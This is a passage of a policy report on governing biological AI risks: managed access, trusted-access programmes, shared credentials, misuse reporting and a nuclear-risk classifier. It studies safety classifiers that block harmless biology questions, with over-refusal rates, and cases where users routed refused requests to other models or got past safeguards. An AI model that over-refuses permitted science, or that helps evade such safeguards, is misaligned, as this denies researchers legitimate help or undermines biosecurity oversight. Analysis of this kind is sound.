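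The arrangement has some weaknesses. IBBIS gives approved users the material itself and then relies mainly on their promises. Alexanian helped to write the study and Microsoft paid for the endowment, so IBBIS is not fully independent of the work it guards, although it seems to have no financial reason to admit or refuse anyone in particular. The case was also relatively easy, because a rich company paid and the material was a single finished collection of data and code. A popular model needs servers, updates and user support every day. Few university laboratories could spend two years deliberating and fund a permanent endowment.

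### Money, licences and trust

Cost was a common problem in the six case studies that Carter and Butchello collected. One describes a small, unnamed international organisation whose study was much like Microsoft's. The organisation had already spent staff time planning how to share its data, and it expected to spend more on verifying each applicant and possibly on lawyers. Smaller organisations also mentioned the cost of cloud computing. Many academic developers have no budget for any of this, and when the student who built a tool graduates, there may be nobody left to answer requests. Two groups at American national laboratories, by contrast, reported no significant difficulty with resources.

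Licences are a less obvious expense, because there is no standard agreement for biological AI tools and each developer has to write one. A small foundation that shares datasets spent a lot of time and legal fees trying to satisfy the different requirements of the scientists who contributed them. The problem gets worse when a tool combines data from several sources, each with its own conditions on ownership, export and publication.

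American officials have begun to address a similar problem with data. In November 2025, the NIH introduced standard terms of access for controlled-data repositories, as well as standards for access requests and the bodies that review them. EBRC, an American engineering biology consortium, wants a single data-use agreement to replace the incompatible ones across federal repositories (EBRC, 2026). Neither would automatically cover models, but a funder could adapt the wording and offer one template for each of NTI's risk levels.

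Openness rules cause problems even for developers who can afford to control access to their models. Most scientific journals and many funders require scientists to make their data and tools openly available. Only federal agencies may consult one national laboratory's detailed model of how epidemics might unfold in the United States. The laboratory can publish its results, but only in the few journals that do not require open access to the model.

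The institutions best able to run a secure platform may also be the ones many users distrust. American national laboratories have the computers, lawyers and security staff, but some of Carter and Butchello's interviewees doubted that scientists from other countries would use a platform run by the US government. One also warned that scientists may not want to identify themselves if they fear their research interests will make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. This concern could apply to Americans as well as foreigners. Platform operators need to know who their users are, so they should at least limit who else can see that information and for what purpose.

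National laboratories could still host tools for their own partners, and an independent non-profit or an international organisation could serve users elsewhere under the same criteria. The developer of a widely used model would then have to persuade both kinds of host to accept its licence.

### What journals and funders could change

Journals could make the Microsoft arrangement routine by accepting managed access as a way to meet their openness rules. They would need to say in advance which risks justify managed access, who may hold the material and how quickly the host must answer requests. Reviewers could examine a model through the host's API and request the weights only if they could not judge the paper without them. One participant in NTI's project suggested that journals create or support platforms for the tools they publish.

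Journals have little influence over developers who don't need to publish in them. Anthony Gitter, a computational biologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told the National Academies workshop that many developers don't care about publications and just post their models online. Others release weights with a preprint, months before an editor makes a decision. Gitter wants open science by default, with controls only for very specific needs, and he thinks developers should consider the risks long before they are ready to share anything.

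Funders can act at that earlier stage. In June 2024 the vaccine funder CEPI, the Global Health Security Fund and the philanthropy Sentinel Bio became the first signatories of the NTI-led Bio Funders Compact. According to NTI's slides in the National Academies' *Responsible Development & Dissemination of AIxBio Models* (2025), signatories promise to review biosecurity before they fund a project, to assess afterwards whether researchers followed good practice, and to name a person or team responsible. The compact is voluntary, and its first signatories fund only a small part of the world's biological research. In the same slides, NTI urges the NIH and the US National Science Foundation to support managed access platforms.

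Financial support may persuade more developers to control access to their models than rules would. Carter and Butchello recommend that funders offer free or cheap hosting to developers who follow suitable access procedures. A university laboratory would then get a maintained website for its model and a record of how many people use it, while someone else checked the users. This seems more likely to work than asking the laboratory to restrict access at its own expense. A funder could also include the cost of an API in the original grant, before the scientists have promised to share the model's weights.

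### CEPI's planned platform

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) is planning a platform that could combine several of these ideas. Carter and Olsen describe it in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine* as a system of AI agents that would help with vaccine development, from the first detection of a pathogen to the application for regulatory approval. Its users would include researchers, public health officials and vaccine manufacturers around the world. Those who wanted riskier data or tools would face stricter checks.

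CEPI has some advantages as a host. It already funds many of the people who would use the platform, so it has contracts with them and knows what they are working on. The same access system would also protect patient records, genetic data and commercial secrets, so biosecurity would not be the only reason to fund it. CEPI is also an international organisation, which may reassure scientists who would not give their details to an American government laboratory.

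Making these decisions fairly will still be difficult. Carter and Olsen want clear, objective criteria that CEPI defines in advance. In March 2026, participants at a Nairobi workshop held by CEPI and the World Health Organization's Africa office stressed that judgements of trustworthiness should depend on context. Both demands are reasonable, but they conflict when a competent scientist lacks the usual credentials. CEPI could define in advance what applicants must prove but accept different kinds of proof, such as a letter from a health ministry instead of a list of publications. Workshop participants also wanted the bodies overseeing these decisions to be representative and transparent.

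Speed matters more here than on most platforms, because CEPI's goal is to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. A 30-day review, the maximum at Biohub, would take almost a third of that time. CEPI would therefore need to verify most users before an outbreak and keep staff available to assess the others within hours or days.

The technical work is only beginning, so CEPI's plans are not yet evidence that managed access works. CEPI's choice of a tiered system is also not an independent endorsement of NTI's framework, because Sarah Carter co-wrote the framework and advises CEPI on biosecurity, and Sentinel Bio paid for NTI's report and is working with CEPI on the platform's safeguards. Jaime Yassif wrote in early 2026 that NTI would next define the risk tiers more clearly and work with partners on a demonstration platform to show how managed access works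 in practice. If NTI and CEPI record how many people they refuse, how long reviews take and how many appeals succeed, others could replace the invented numbers above with real ones.

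## Giving vetted researchers fuller access to general-purpose models

OpenAI and Anthropic limit what the public versions of their general-purpose models will do in biology and chemistry, and offer a less restricted version to users they have vetted. They call this trusted access. The developer of a biological AI tool can ask every user why they want it, since most of them are scientists, but this would not be sensible for general-purpose models, whose users include schoolchildren and accountants.

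The limits inevitably affect some legitimate scientists, because a vaccine designer and an attacker may ask the same question. Many chatbots, for example, refuse to say which mutations help the COVID-19 virus spread. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience finds such refusals frustrating but thinks they are right, according to Vesti.bg's *Твърде опасен за хората?*, a Bulgarian report on an article in *TIME*.

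### How often safeguards block harmless requests

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that look for risky requests. If a biology question triggers one, the system switches to a less capable fallback model. Anthropic admitted at the time that it had deliberately made the safeguards cautious and that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them.

Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Anthropic's early data showed fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions, but notes that nobody had independently verified the figure. The figure is also an average across all users, most of whom seldom ask about biology, so the rate for biologists could be much higher.

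An informal test that seconds0 published online in June suggests it was. Fable 5 blocked 43 of 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions, including 11 of 15 on virology and all 15 on high-school biology. It blocked none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered all 120. Working scientists don't usually ask exam questions, but a classifier that blocks all 15 high-school biology questions is clearly too sensitive.

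Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports that a later update to the safeguards cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing. Anthropic expected users to notice the change mostly in everyday health and educational questions, so virologists may have benefited less.

*Claude Mythos 5.2*, from Anthropic, gives a more recent comparison. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, the public model scored 74.6% and the version for vetted users scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the public model's safeguards intervened. The safeguards therefore seem to hinder most scientists very little, though this average could hide a large effect on the few who study dangerous pathogens.

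Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for how often its models refused a set of questions about biological risk. GPT-6 Astra, the public model, refused 29.2% of them. GPT-Rosalind-6, the version for approved organisations, refused 9.4%, and its predecessor, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, refused 1.8%. These percentages don't measure how often OpenAI wrongly blocks real scientists, because the questions cover the stages of making a biological threat and some of the refusals may have been correct.

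### One model under two names

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is available only through trusted access programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Their successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, follow the same pattern.

OpenAI has moved to a similar arrangement. It gave GPT-Rosalind-5.5 additional biology training, but Infobae reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI changed only what the model will answer and who may use it. On the biological risk questions, GPT-Rosalind-6 got 78.3% right and Astra got 63.3%, with refusals not counted as correct. Since the weights are identical, Astra's extra refusals probably explain most of the difference.

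This makes a restricted version much cheaper to offer, because the company does not have to train a second model. But it also makes the vetting much more important. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes trusted access as that model's "primary safeguard". The model still refused clearly malicious requests, but OpenAI did not use automated monitors to block unsafe answers in real time. OpenAI looked for misuse and could act afterwards, but by then the user might already have the answer.

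### The programmes in late 2026

The table compares the two main programmes for life scientists. Some of Anthropic's entries are incomplete because its product page for Mythos 5.2 omits those details.

| | OpenAI (GPT-Rosalind) | Anthropic (Claude Mythos 5.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations with a business or enterprise agreement; laboratories at US universities; selected government bodies; biodefence projects in any country | Life science researchers, through the Life Sciences Verification Program; detailed criteria not on the product page |
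| What the company checks | Identity, business details, purpose of the research, safety oversight and security | Not on the product page |
| What approval unlocks | Help with advanced biology that the public model may refuse; requests for help with weapons remain blocked | The same model as Fable 5.2, with fewer restrictions on advanced life science work |
| What the company monitors | Signs of misuse in accounts and organisations, with automated classifiers and some specialist review | Usage data, which it keeps for 30 days by default |
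| Who can withdraw access | OpenAI; customers must also remove staff who no longer need it | Anthropic, as the host; rules for withdrawal not on the product page |

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two levels of approval. The Discovery tier is for everyday work such as reviewing papers, analysing data and planning experiments. Its users get the older 5.5 model and stricter monitoring. The Research tier is for work at the frontier of biology and includes GPT-Rosalind-6. An organisation needs separate approval to use either tier through the API and may not share its access with outsiders. Infobae reports that a qualified person must review the model's output before it informs an experiment or publication.

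Applicants have to show more than a respectable research project. On an earlier form, *Request access*, OpenAI asked for procedures for reporting misconduct, controls against insider misuse and a named person responsible for safety. It also checked a government identity document.

OpenAI started Rosalind Biodefense in May 2026 for people working on defences against outbreaks and biological attacks. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, the company pays for developers' use of the model in projects such as early detection and DNA screening. American government bodies and allied partners with public health or biodefence missions get access through a separate route. The first users included Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, CEPI and Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which develops screening for DNA orders.

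Applicants to OpenAI describe their project, security and plans for sharing the results. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* says the company reviews applications as they arrive and cannot give detailed feedback to teams it turns down, although they may submit a revised proposal. A team that doesn't know whether OpenAI objected to its science or its computer security will find it hard to write a better application. IBBIS handles requests for Microsoft's sensitive data better, because it gives reasons for its decisions and accepts appeals.

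Anthropic's programme for biologists developed more slowly. In June the company had no clear timeline for wider access to Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). IntuitionLabs described the Life Sciences Verification Program as invitation-only after the release of Mythos 5.1 in September. By late November researchers could apply.

Google DeepMind's stated plans are much less specific. Google restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon and tentatively offered models to the UK AI Biosecurity Lab, but neither step shows how an ordinary biologist would apply for access, what Google would check or log, or when it would withdraw access.

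None of these access programmes is designed for all CBRN research. OpenAI looks for a "life sciences or related mission", so a chemist who destroys old nerve agents would have to argue that the work is related. Nuclear and radiological specialists fit even less well, though many work for governments that can negotiate directly with the companies.

Trusted access can also leave scientists with an older model than the public has. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra after GPT-Rosalind-6 and rates the newer model High in biology and chemistry. An approved scientist may have to choose between Astra, which is newer, and GPT-Rosalind-6, which refuses less.

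Neither OpenAI's help and biodefence application pages nor Anthropic's product page gives approval rates or waiting times. Both companies could easily publish these figures. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the programmes solve the problem of blocked research or merely give a few well-known institutions a way around it.

### Letting each company decide

In a hypothetical case, several people near a public health laboratory in Zambia have caught an animal virus. The laboratory's 20 scientists want to know whether the virus's mutations could help it spread from person to person. Public chatbots refuse many questions of this kind. The scientists would like fuller access to models from three companies so that they can compare the models' answers.

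At present the laboratory would have to persuade each company separately. OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*, a plan announced in October, is for American universities, so the laboratory could not use it. Rosalind Biodefense would be the best place to start because it accepts applicants from anywhere, but the laboratory would still have to demonstrate good security and controls against misuse by insiders. These criteria also favour established institutions, since a pharmaceutical company has whole departments for this work and a laboratory of 20 people may have only one IT manager.

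Suppose each of three applications takes 40 hours of staff time (all figures in this example are invented). Together they would take 120 hours, probably during an outbreak, and all three companies would then hold identity documents and details of unpublished research. Approval does not guarantee much privacy either. OpenAI warns that access to GPT-Rosalind does not by itself turn on zero data retention, under which the company would not keep a customer's data.

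The main advantage of company vetting is that the company knows what its model can do and can compare a researcher's later requests with their stated purpose. A wrong approval also gives an attacker access to only one company's model. But if three companies each independently caught 80% of attackers, an attacker who applied to all three would have a 49% chance of being approved by at least one.

### A shared credential

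The companies could instead recognise a single credential. An independent organisation would verify the laboratory's identity, its work and its safety arrangements, then issue a digitally signed certificate. Each company would check that the certificate was genuine and that the issuer had not cancelled it, then ask the laboratory only about the particular project.

Genetics already has a technical model for this. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, a standards body, designed a digital "passport" that carries signed statements about a researcher, such as where they work and which restricted datasets they may use. Different organisations can sign different statements. AI companies would need to add information about biosafety. They would also need to agree on how much evidence each statement requires, which is harder than agreeing on a file format.

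The Zambian laboratory would spend 40 hours on the credential and five on each company's questions, for a total of 55 hours instead of 120. Only the issuer would need to see or keep passports and other identity documents, and it would not have to know what anyone asked the models. However, the issuer would become an attractive target for hackers and would need money for security and staff. The companies should pay for most of this, because they would save on vetting and because fees would discourage small laboratories.

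Whether the credential reduced favouritism would depend on who issued it. A single office in San Francisco might reject the laboratory because nobody there had heard of it, and the laboratory would then lose access to all three models. A regional public health body would probably know the laboratory already. Several issuers could apply common standards, and a laboratory rejected by one could appeal to another.

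With a shared check, one wrong approval would open every model, but if the models are similar, a second may add little once an attacker has the first. Suppose three companies could use either separate checks or one shared check, and each check caught 80% of attackers. An attacker would have a 49% chance of getting at least one model under separate checks, and a 20% chance of getting all three under the shared check. The expected number of models is 0.6 either way. In practice the difference would be smaller, because separate checks would not be fully independent and the same forged letter could fool several companies. The shared credential would be much more dangerous if companies took it as a reason to stop monitoring its holders.

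### Government accreditation

Governments already vet some scientists. In the United States, laboratories that want to hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register under the Federal Select Agent Program, and the FBI checks the people who will have access to them. A similar government scheme for access to AI models could use criminal records and intelligence that companies and non-profits cannot see. Governments can also inspect a laboratory and prosecute someone who lies on an application.

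Some people think companies should never make such decisions. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for regulation, points out that companies do not decide how much pollution may go into drinking water, according to Vesti.bg. The comparison is fair with regard to accountability, because an official may have to give reasons for a refusal and defend it in court, while OpenAI can reject an application without detailed feedback.

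The American experience in June 2026 was less encouraging. OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers approved by the Trump administration, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). OpenAI accepted this temporarily but did not want it to become "the long-term default". Earlier that month, the order that forced Anthropic to suspend its models had barred foreign nationals from using them. The concern was hacking rather than biology, but the government could use the same power to suddenly cut off foreign biologists' access.

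An American public health laboratory might find government accreditation the easiest of the three options, because officials already know it as a government body. The Zambian laboratory would need the US government to recognise Zambian accreditation or agree to inspect a laboratory in Zambia. Its scientists might also hesitate to tell a foreign government which viruses they were studying. Inspections would cost taxpayers far more than reading forms. A wrong approval could give someone access to as many models as a shared credential issued by mistake, and companies might be reluctant to question a user the government had endorsed.

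A shared credential with several issuers seems the best basis, provided governments do the checks that only they can do. They could compare applicants' names with their own records and tell the issuer whether to investigate further, without disclosing the intelligence or choosing which laboratories get access. Each company would still decide whether a project justified the Research tier or its equivalent, and could still suspend users. The Zambian laboratory could get its credential before the next outbreak and would then need approval only for the new project.

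## Sharing warnings between companies, governments and researchers

Companies, governments and scientists have to warn one another about threats that vetting misses. Vetting determines who gets fuller access to a model, but it does not help a company recognise an attacker who never applies or learn that an approved user has come under investigation.

Companies can see what their users ask, and governments have intelligence about who might want a weapon. Hersman (2026), a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, argues in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that companies need this intelligence to design safeguards against real threats instead of theoretical ones. Agencies, in turn, need quick and consistent reports of suspicious behaviour to spot patterns.

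Academic scientists can help interpret warnings. A virologist can often tell that a request is routine even though it alarms a software engineer, and a university's biosafety officer knows which projects the university has approved. Researchers who test models also find ways past the safeguards and need somewhere safe to report them.

### Why cybersecurity is ahead

Cyberattacks happen every day, so companies and governments have had a lot of practice warning each other. Many industries have an Information Sharing and Analysis Center for this purpose. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, has published a playbook on how AI developers can voluntarily share information about incidents. Hersman points out that biology has no established equivalent between government and the AI industry. Real cases are rare, and much of what governments know about them is highly classified.

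Clues about cyberattacks are also easier to share than clues about biological threats. When Anthropic exposed a network of fake dating apps in September 2026, it published the web domains and a network address involved, which any other company could block the same day. The equivalent clues in biology are a scientist's name, an institute and a description of an experiment. Companies can't block an experiment with a firewall, and publishing these details could ruin an innocent person's career or give an attacker ideas.

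### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers the dating apps, also describes five cases of scientists using Claude for research that could make viruses or toxins more dangerous. Anthropic believes no private company had published such evidence before.

The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicant proposed to alter a virus in ways that might make it more harmful. Anthropic investigated further because the work would take place at a military research institute. It found that the request had come through an unauthorised service whose customers included dozens of life scientists, and that the service sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude refused them.

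In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on a virus with pandemic potential. Anthropic's safeguards confined the work to its weakest models, and the company estimates that the help was limited and mostly clerical. In the third case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on how a virus evades the immune system. The classifier allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

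The other two cases concerned toxins, and the researchers mostly described medical purposes. The classifier rarely intervened, because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons and not to judge experts working on new molecules.

Anthropic banned the accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. In the first case, it also told the affected AI companies and government authorities, and worked with partners to take down the networks the service relied on. The operator of the service returned within days. Anthropic does not name the authorities or say what they did, and it does not say whom it told about the other four cases.

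Anthropic says the people involved are working scientists and that it does not claim they intended harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, called the situation "incredibly nuanced", according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*.

Anthropic was suspicious partly because the users hid their identities and locations. That evidence is weakened by the fact that Anthropic does not offer Claude in those regions, so a scientist there with innocent aims would also have to hide. In the fifth case, the researcher asked Claude to keep the identities of a toxin and a viral protein vague in progress reports. Regional restrictions are less able to explain this request, although a scientist might also make it to protect unpublished work.

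A scientist could be working for a weapons programme without knowing it, so even clear evidence of good intentions would not rule out a threat. Anthropic cites the Soviet programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Only an intelligence agency is likely to discover such a link, which is a strong argument for alerting one.

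Anthropic chose the five cases as illustrations, so they do not show how common such research is. When the company searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic's work with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) shows how a company and a government can cooperate while both keep their secrets. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, and that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

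After a year of tests, the NNSA wrote a shareable list of warning signs that distinguishes worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that works much like an email spam filter.

Checking the classifier was harder. Anthropic avoided testing it on real conversations to protect its users' data, and the NNSA could not explain every judgement without revealing classified information. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran these through the classifier, and the NNSA checked whether the labels were right. The two sides then refined the classifier and repeated the test.

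Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful. If there were about 300 prompts, only around 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations would have roughly a one in eleven chance of flagging none of those 80. As with vetting applicants, even a small error rate matters when nearly all conversations are harmless, because most alarms would then be false.

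The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a portion of real traffic. During a period of news about the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing events. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know that it was running. Anthropic has given no detection rate for real conversations, and one would be hard to measure because the company does not know about the conversations the classifier missed.

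Anthropic promised to share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could work with the NNSA in the same way. The approach would be harder to copy for biology. One agency holds much of the American government's knowledge of nuclear weapons and can say with authority which questions are worrying, but knowledge about viruses is spread across thousands of universities and hospitals. Anthropic's five cases also show that the same question can come from a vaccine project or a weapons programme.

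### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

All the Forum's member companies signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about serious risks from their models, including CBRN risks. The agreement covers flaws in models, such as a way of getting past the safeguards, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. It also covers threats, which the Forum defines as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it.

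A company that receives information may use it only for purposes on an agreed list. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine categories of permitted use, including improving safeguards, testing models and detecting misuse. A company that learned about a weakness in a competitor's model could therefore use the information to fix its own model but not to win over the competitor's customers.

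In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found it unclear how the agreement worked in practice. The Frontier Model Forum has since given a few details. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, its February 2026 progress update, reports that members have exchanged safety protocols, collections of techniques for defeating safeguards, and information about security flaws. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for biological prompts that could be innocent or dangerous. It says the sharing has made members' models safer, but it has not published how many warnings members exchanged or what changed as a result.

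The definition of a threat clearly covers someone who tricks a model or uses a stolen account, but it may not cover a paying customer who asks a series of questions about a virus that are individually reasonable but alarming as a whole. The agreement also does not cover DNA manufacturers, universities or most developers of biological AI tools. As of May 2026, the Forum was planning to include other frontier AI companies and exploring how to share information with governments.

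### Obstacles and remedies

Secrecy is the first obstacle for governments. Security clearances take a long time to get, and the United States generally gives them only to its citizens, which excludes many people at AI companies. Hersman proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, with secure computers and a small group of cleared experts from government and industry. Its staff would write less secret versions of intelligence reports for people without clearance, much as the NNSA did with its list. She would start with biological risks. The centre would also run classified tests of models, and companies would help govern it so that information flowed both ways.

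Users' privacy gives companies a different reason to hold back. People tell chatbots about their health and their unpublished ideas, and most of the users a classifier flags will have done nothing wrong. Hersman would let companies share suspicious patterns and risky prompts but not identifiable user logs. But an agency that isn't told a user's name cannot check whether it already knows the person. A sensible compromise would be for the company to describe the behaviour anonymously at first, and to identify the user only if the agency obtained a legal order or lives were in immediate danger.

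Competition law makes companies' lawyers wary of any exchange between rivals, since companies could use it to coordinate prices or exclude a newcomer. The Forum deals with this by limiting what members share and how they may use it. Hersman cites a 2014 statement by the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission as a precedent for well-designed information sharing, and suggests that an independent body could pool anonymised data so that companies need not exchange it directly. If every company automatically banned everyone on a shared list of banned users, one company's mistake could cut a scientist off from all the best models. Each company should instead treat a warning as a reason to examine the account and make its own decision.

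Liability may be the hardest obstacle to sharing warnings. A company that sends someone a finding about weapons may break export control law, and Hersman observes that this makes silence the safer choice. To prove that a model will help with a weapon, outside researchers may have to make it produce dangerous information, which could break the company's rules or the law.

In a report on AI and CBRN threats released in June 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security recommended a "safe harbor" that would let people report vulnerabilities to the government without fear of prosecution, according to GZERO Media. Defense One (2024) noted that the report's findings were not enforceable, so the recommendation did not protect anyone by itself.

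A law that did so would need clear limits. It should stop officials from using a company's own honest report to punish it, but should not excuse a company that knew about a flaw for months and did nothing. Investigators should therefore still be able to use evidence they obtain elsewhere. Hersman wants firewalls to keep shared data out of punitive regulation and law enforcement. Taken literally, this could prevent the police from acting on a warning about an attacker, so the protection should cover only the people who report.

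American companies have a recent reason to want such protection. Hersman writes that trust is low after the government forced Anthropic to suspend Mythos and Fable in June 2026. A company might reasonably fear that a frank report about its next model would lead to another forced suspension. The Forum adds that companies will share less if taking part in a voluntary exchange can trigger the incident reports that some laws require.

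Publicity can also discourage honesty. Anthropic had said that it was not accusing the scientists of intending harm, but Engadget's headline described them as furthering "biological weapon research". Another company might decide that it is better to ban such users quietly. A confidential channel would help, especially if an independent body later published combined figures from all the companies, so that no company was singled out. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and treats anonymity and the reporting of near misses as important design choices. Anonymity matters for near misses because a company can easily conceal one and has little reason to admit it under its own name.

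### From signal to action

Once people are willing to share warnings, somebody still has to decide which ones to send and what to do about them. A workable process has four steps:

1. Triage sorts the alarms. Software ranks flagged conversations by how much harm they could lead to. Companies cannot avoid this step, given that Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts for all kinds of violations in the second half of 2025, about 8,000 a day, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).
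2. People review the most serious cases. An investigator and a scientist with relevant expertise read the account's wider history, look up the user's institution and work out what the model actually contributed.
3. The company notifies those who can do something about it. Another AI company can look for the same user or technique. A government can investigate suspected weapons work, and a university can ask about a puzzling project. A DNA manufacturer can look again at an order. For a chemical or radiological case, the right contact might be a supplier of precursors or the regulator that licenses radioactive sources. Each recipient should get only the details it needs.
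4. The recipients respond and report back. A company that never hears whether its warnings were useful cannot learn which ones to send.

Banning a user cuts off the model's help immediately, but it also alerts the user and prevents the company from seeing what they do next. An agency might prefer to watch the user for another week. The company should not keep giving dangerous help during that week, but it could leave the account open and block the riskiest answers. Companies and agencies should agree in advance on how to handle such cases, since there will be little time to negotiate during a real one.

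The Forum warns that being able to receive reports does not mean being able to act on them, and recent American experience supports this. The White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security by the end of Joe Biden's presidency, but under Donald Trump there were times when nobody there worked only on biosecurity, according to former officials cited in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The administration says it remains committed to the issue, and The Jerusalem Post relays a report that OpenAI has briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks. Such briefings help officials understand the technology, but they do not establish who would respond to an urgent call from a company outside office hours.

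### Agreeing on triggers before a crisis

Even a well-staffed office can waste days arguing about whether a warning is serious. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) thinks governments should decide beforehand what makes a warning serious. He gives an example from 2023, when bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. If a pandemic was starting, the government would have to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days.

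Panjabi advised waiting. His team had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained spread from person to person. They compared data from nearby emergency rooms with data from earlier years, found no unexpected rise in cases and did not alert the president. Agreeing on the trigger in advance protected them from both overreacting and ignoring a real emergency.

Panjabi wants similar triggers for AI and biology, each paired with an action:

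| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert's judgement | Independent evaluators test models before release |
| Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence from a DNA manufacturer, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Biological design tools include watermarks and tracing |
| Evidence shows that AI has greatly reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | Governments expand screening at DNA manufacturers, remotely operated laboratories and makers of desktop DNA synthesisers |

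He leaves out cases where a chatbot answers a dangerous question, because an answer is still a long way from a working pathogen. Excluding them would prevent a lot of panic over screenshots of these answers.

But the actions are less convincing than the triggers. In 2023 the trigger would have released money for vaccines, which a government can do in an emergency. Watermarks and tracing have to exist before anyone orders a dangerous sequence, or the manufacturer may not be able to tell that AI designed it. Independent testing also has to come early, because it is one of the ways to discover that AI can replace expert judgement. Governments should start on these measures before the triggers are met.

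The triggers also need more precise wording. Epidemiologists know how to look for sustained spread between people, and the emergency room data was available when Panjabi's team asked for it. But nobody routinely collects data on how much hands-on experience dangerous work requires, and a laboratory trial like Active Site's takes months. An official who has to act within days needs a trigger that can be observed sooner. For example, if two companies independently reported that novices had used their models to get past the same difficult laboratory step, a named official could have 24 hours to bring the companies and outside biologists together. The companies could tighten access to that kind of help until the group had reviewed the evidence.

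## Getting competing companies to keep the same rules

When a company tightens access to a risky capability, it loses some customers, who can go to competitors that have not. A company may therefore drop a safeguard even if it would prefer that every company keep it.

### An invented example with two companies

Two AI companies, A and B, each decide whether to restrict a risky biological capability. The table shows what each would gain, in invented units, after subtracting the harm it expects.

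| | B restricts | B does not restrict |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | A gets 9, B gets 9 | A gets 4, B gets 10 |
| A does not restrict | A gets 10, B gets 4 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |

If B restricts, A gets 9 by restricting too and 10 by not restricting. If B does not restrict, A gets 4 by restricting and 6 by not restricting. Whatever B does, A therefore does better by not restricting, and B is in the same position. Each ends up with 6 when both could have had 9. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

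Suppose a regulator fines any company that does not restrict. If B restricts, A gets 9 by restricting and 10 minus the fine by not restricting, so a fine above 1 is enough to change A's choice. If B does not restrict, A gets 4 by restricting and 6 minus the fine by not restricting, so the fine has to exceed 2. A fine above 2 therefore makes restricting the best choice whatever the other company does.

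With a fine between 1 and 2, each company is willing to restrict only if it expects the other to. At 1.5, for example, A prefers to restrict if B does (9 against 8.5) but not if B doesn't (4 against 4.5). If A is unsure what B will do, it should restrict when it thinks the probability that B will restrict is greater than 2 minus the fine, which is 50% for a fine of 1.5 and 80% for a fine of 1.2.

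In this example, every offender is fined. If the regulator caught only one in four, the fine would have to exceed 8, instead of 2, to have the same deterrent effect.

The example counts only the companies' gains and losses, although most victims of an attack would be other people. It also assumes the companies choose only once, while real companies release models every few months and can respond to each other. A company that stops restricting gains 1 the first time, but loses 3 every time afterwards if its rival stops too. Two patient companies might therefore keep a rule without a fine, provided each could see what the other was doing. This would be much harder with ten companies, or if one published its model weights.

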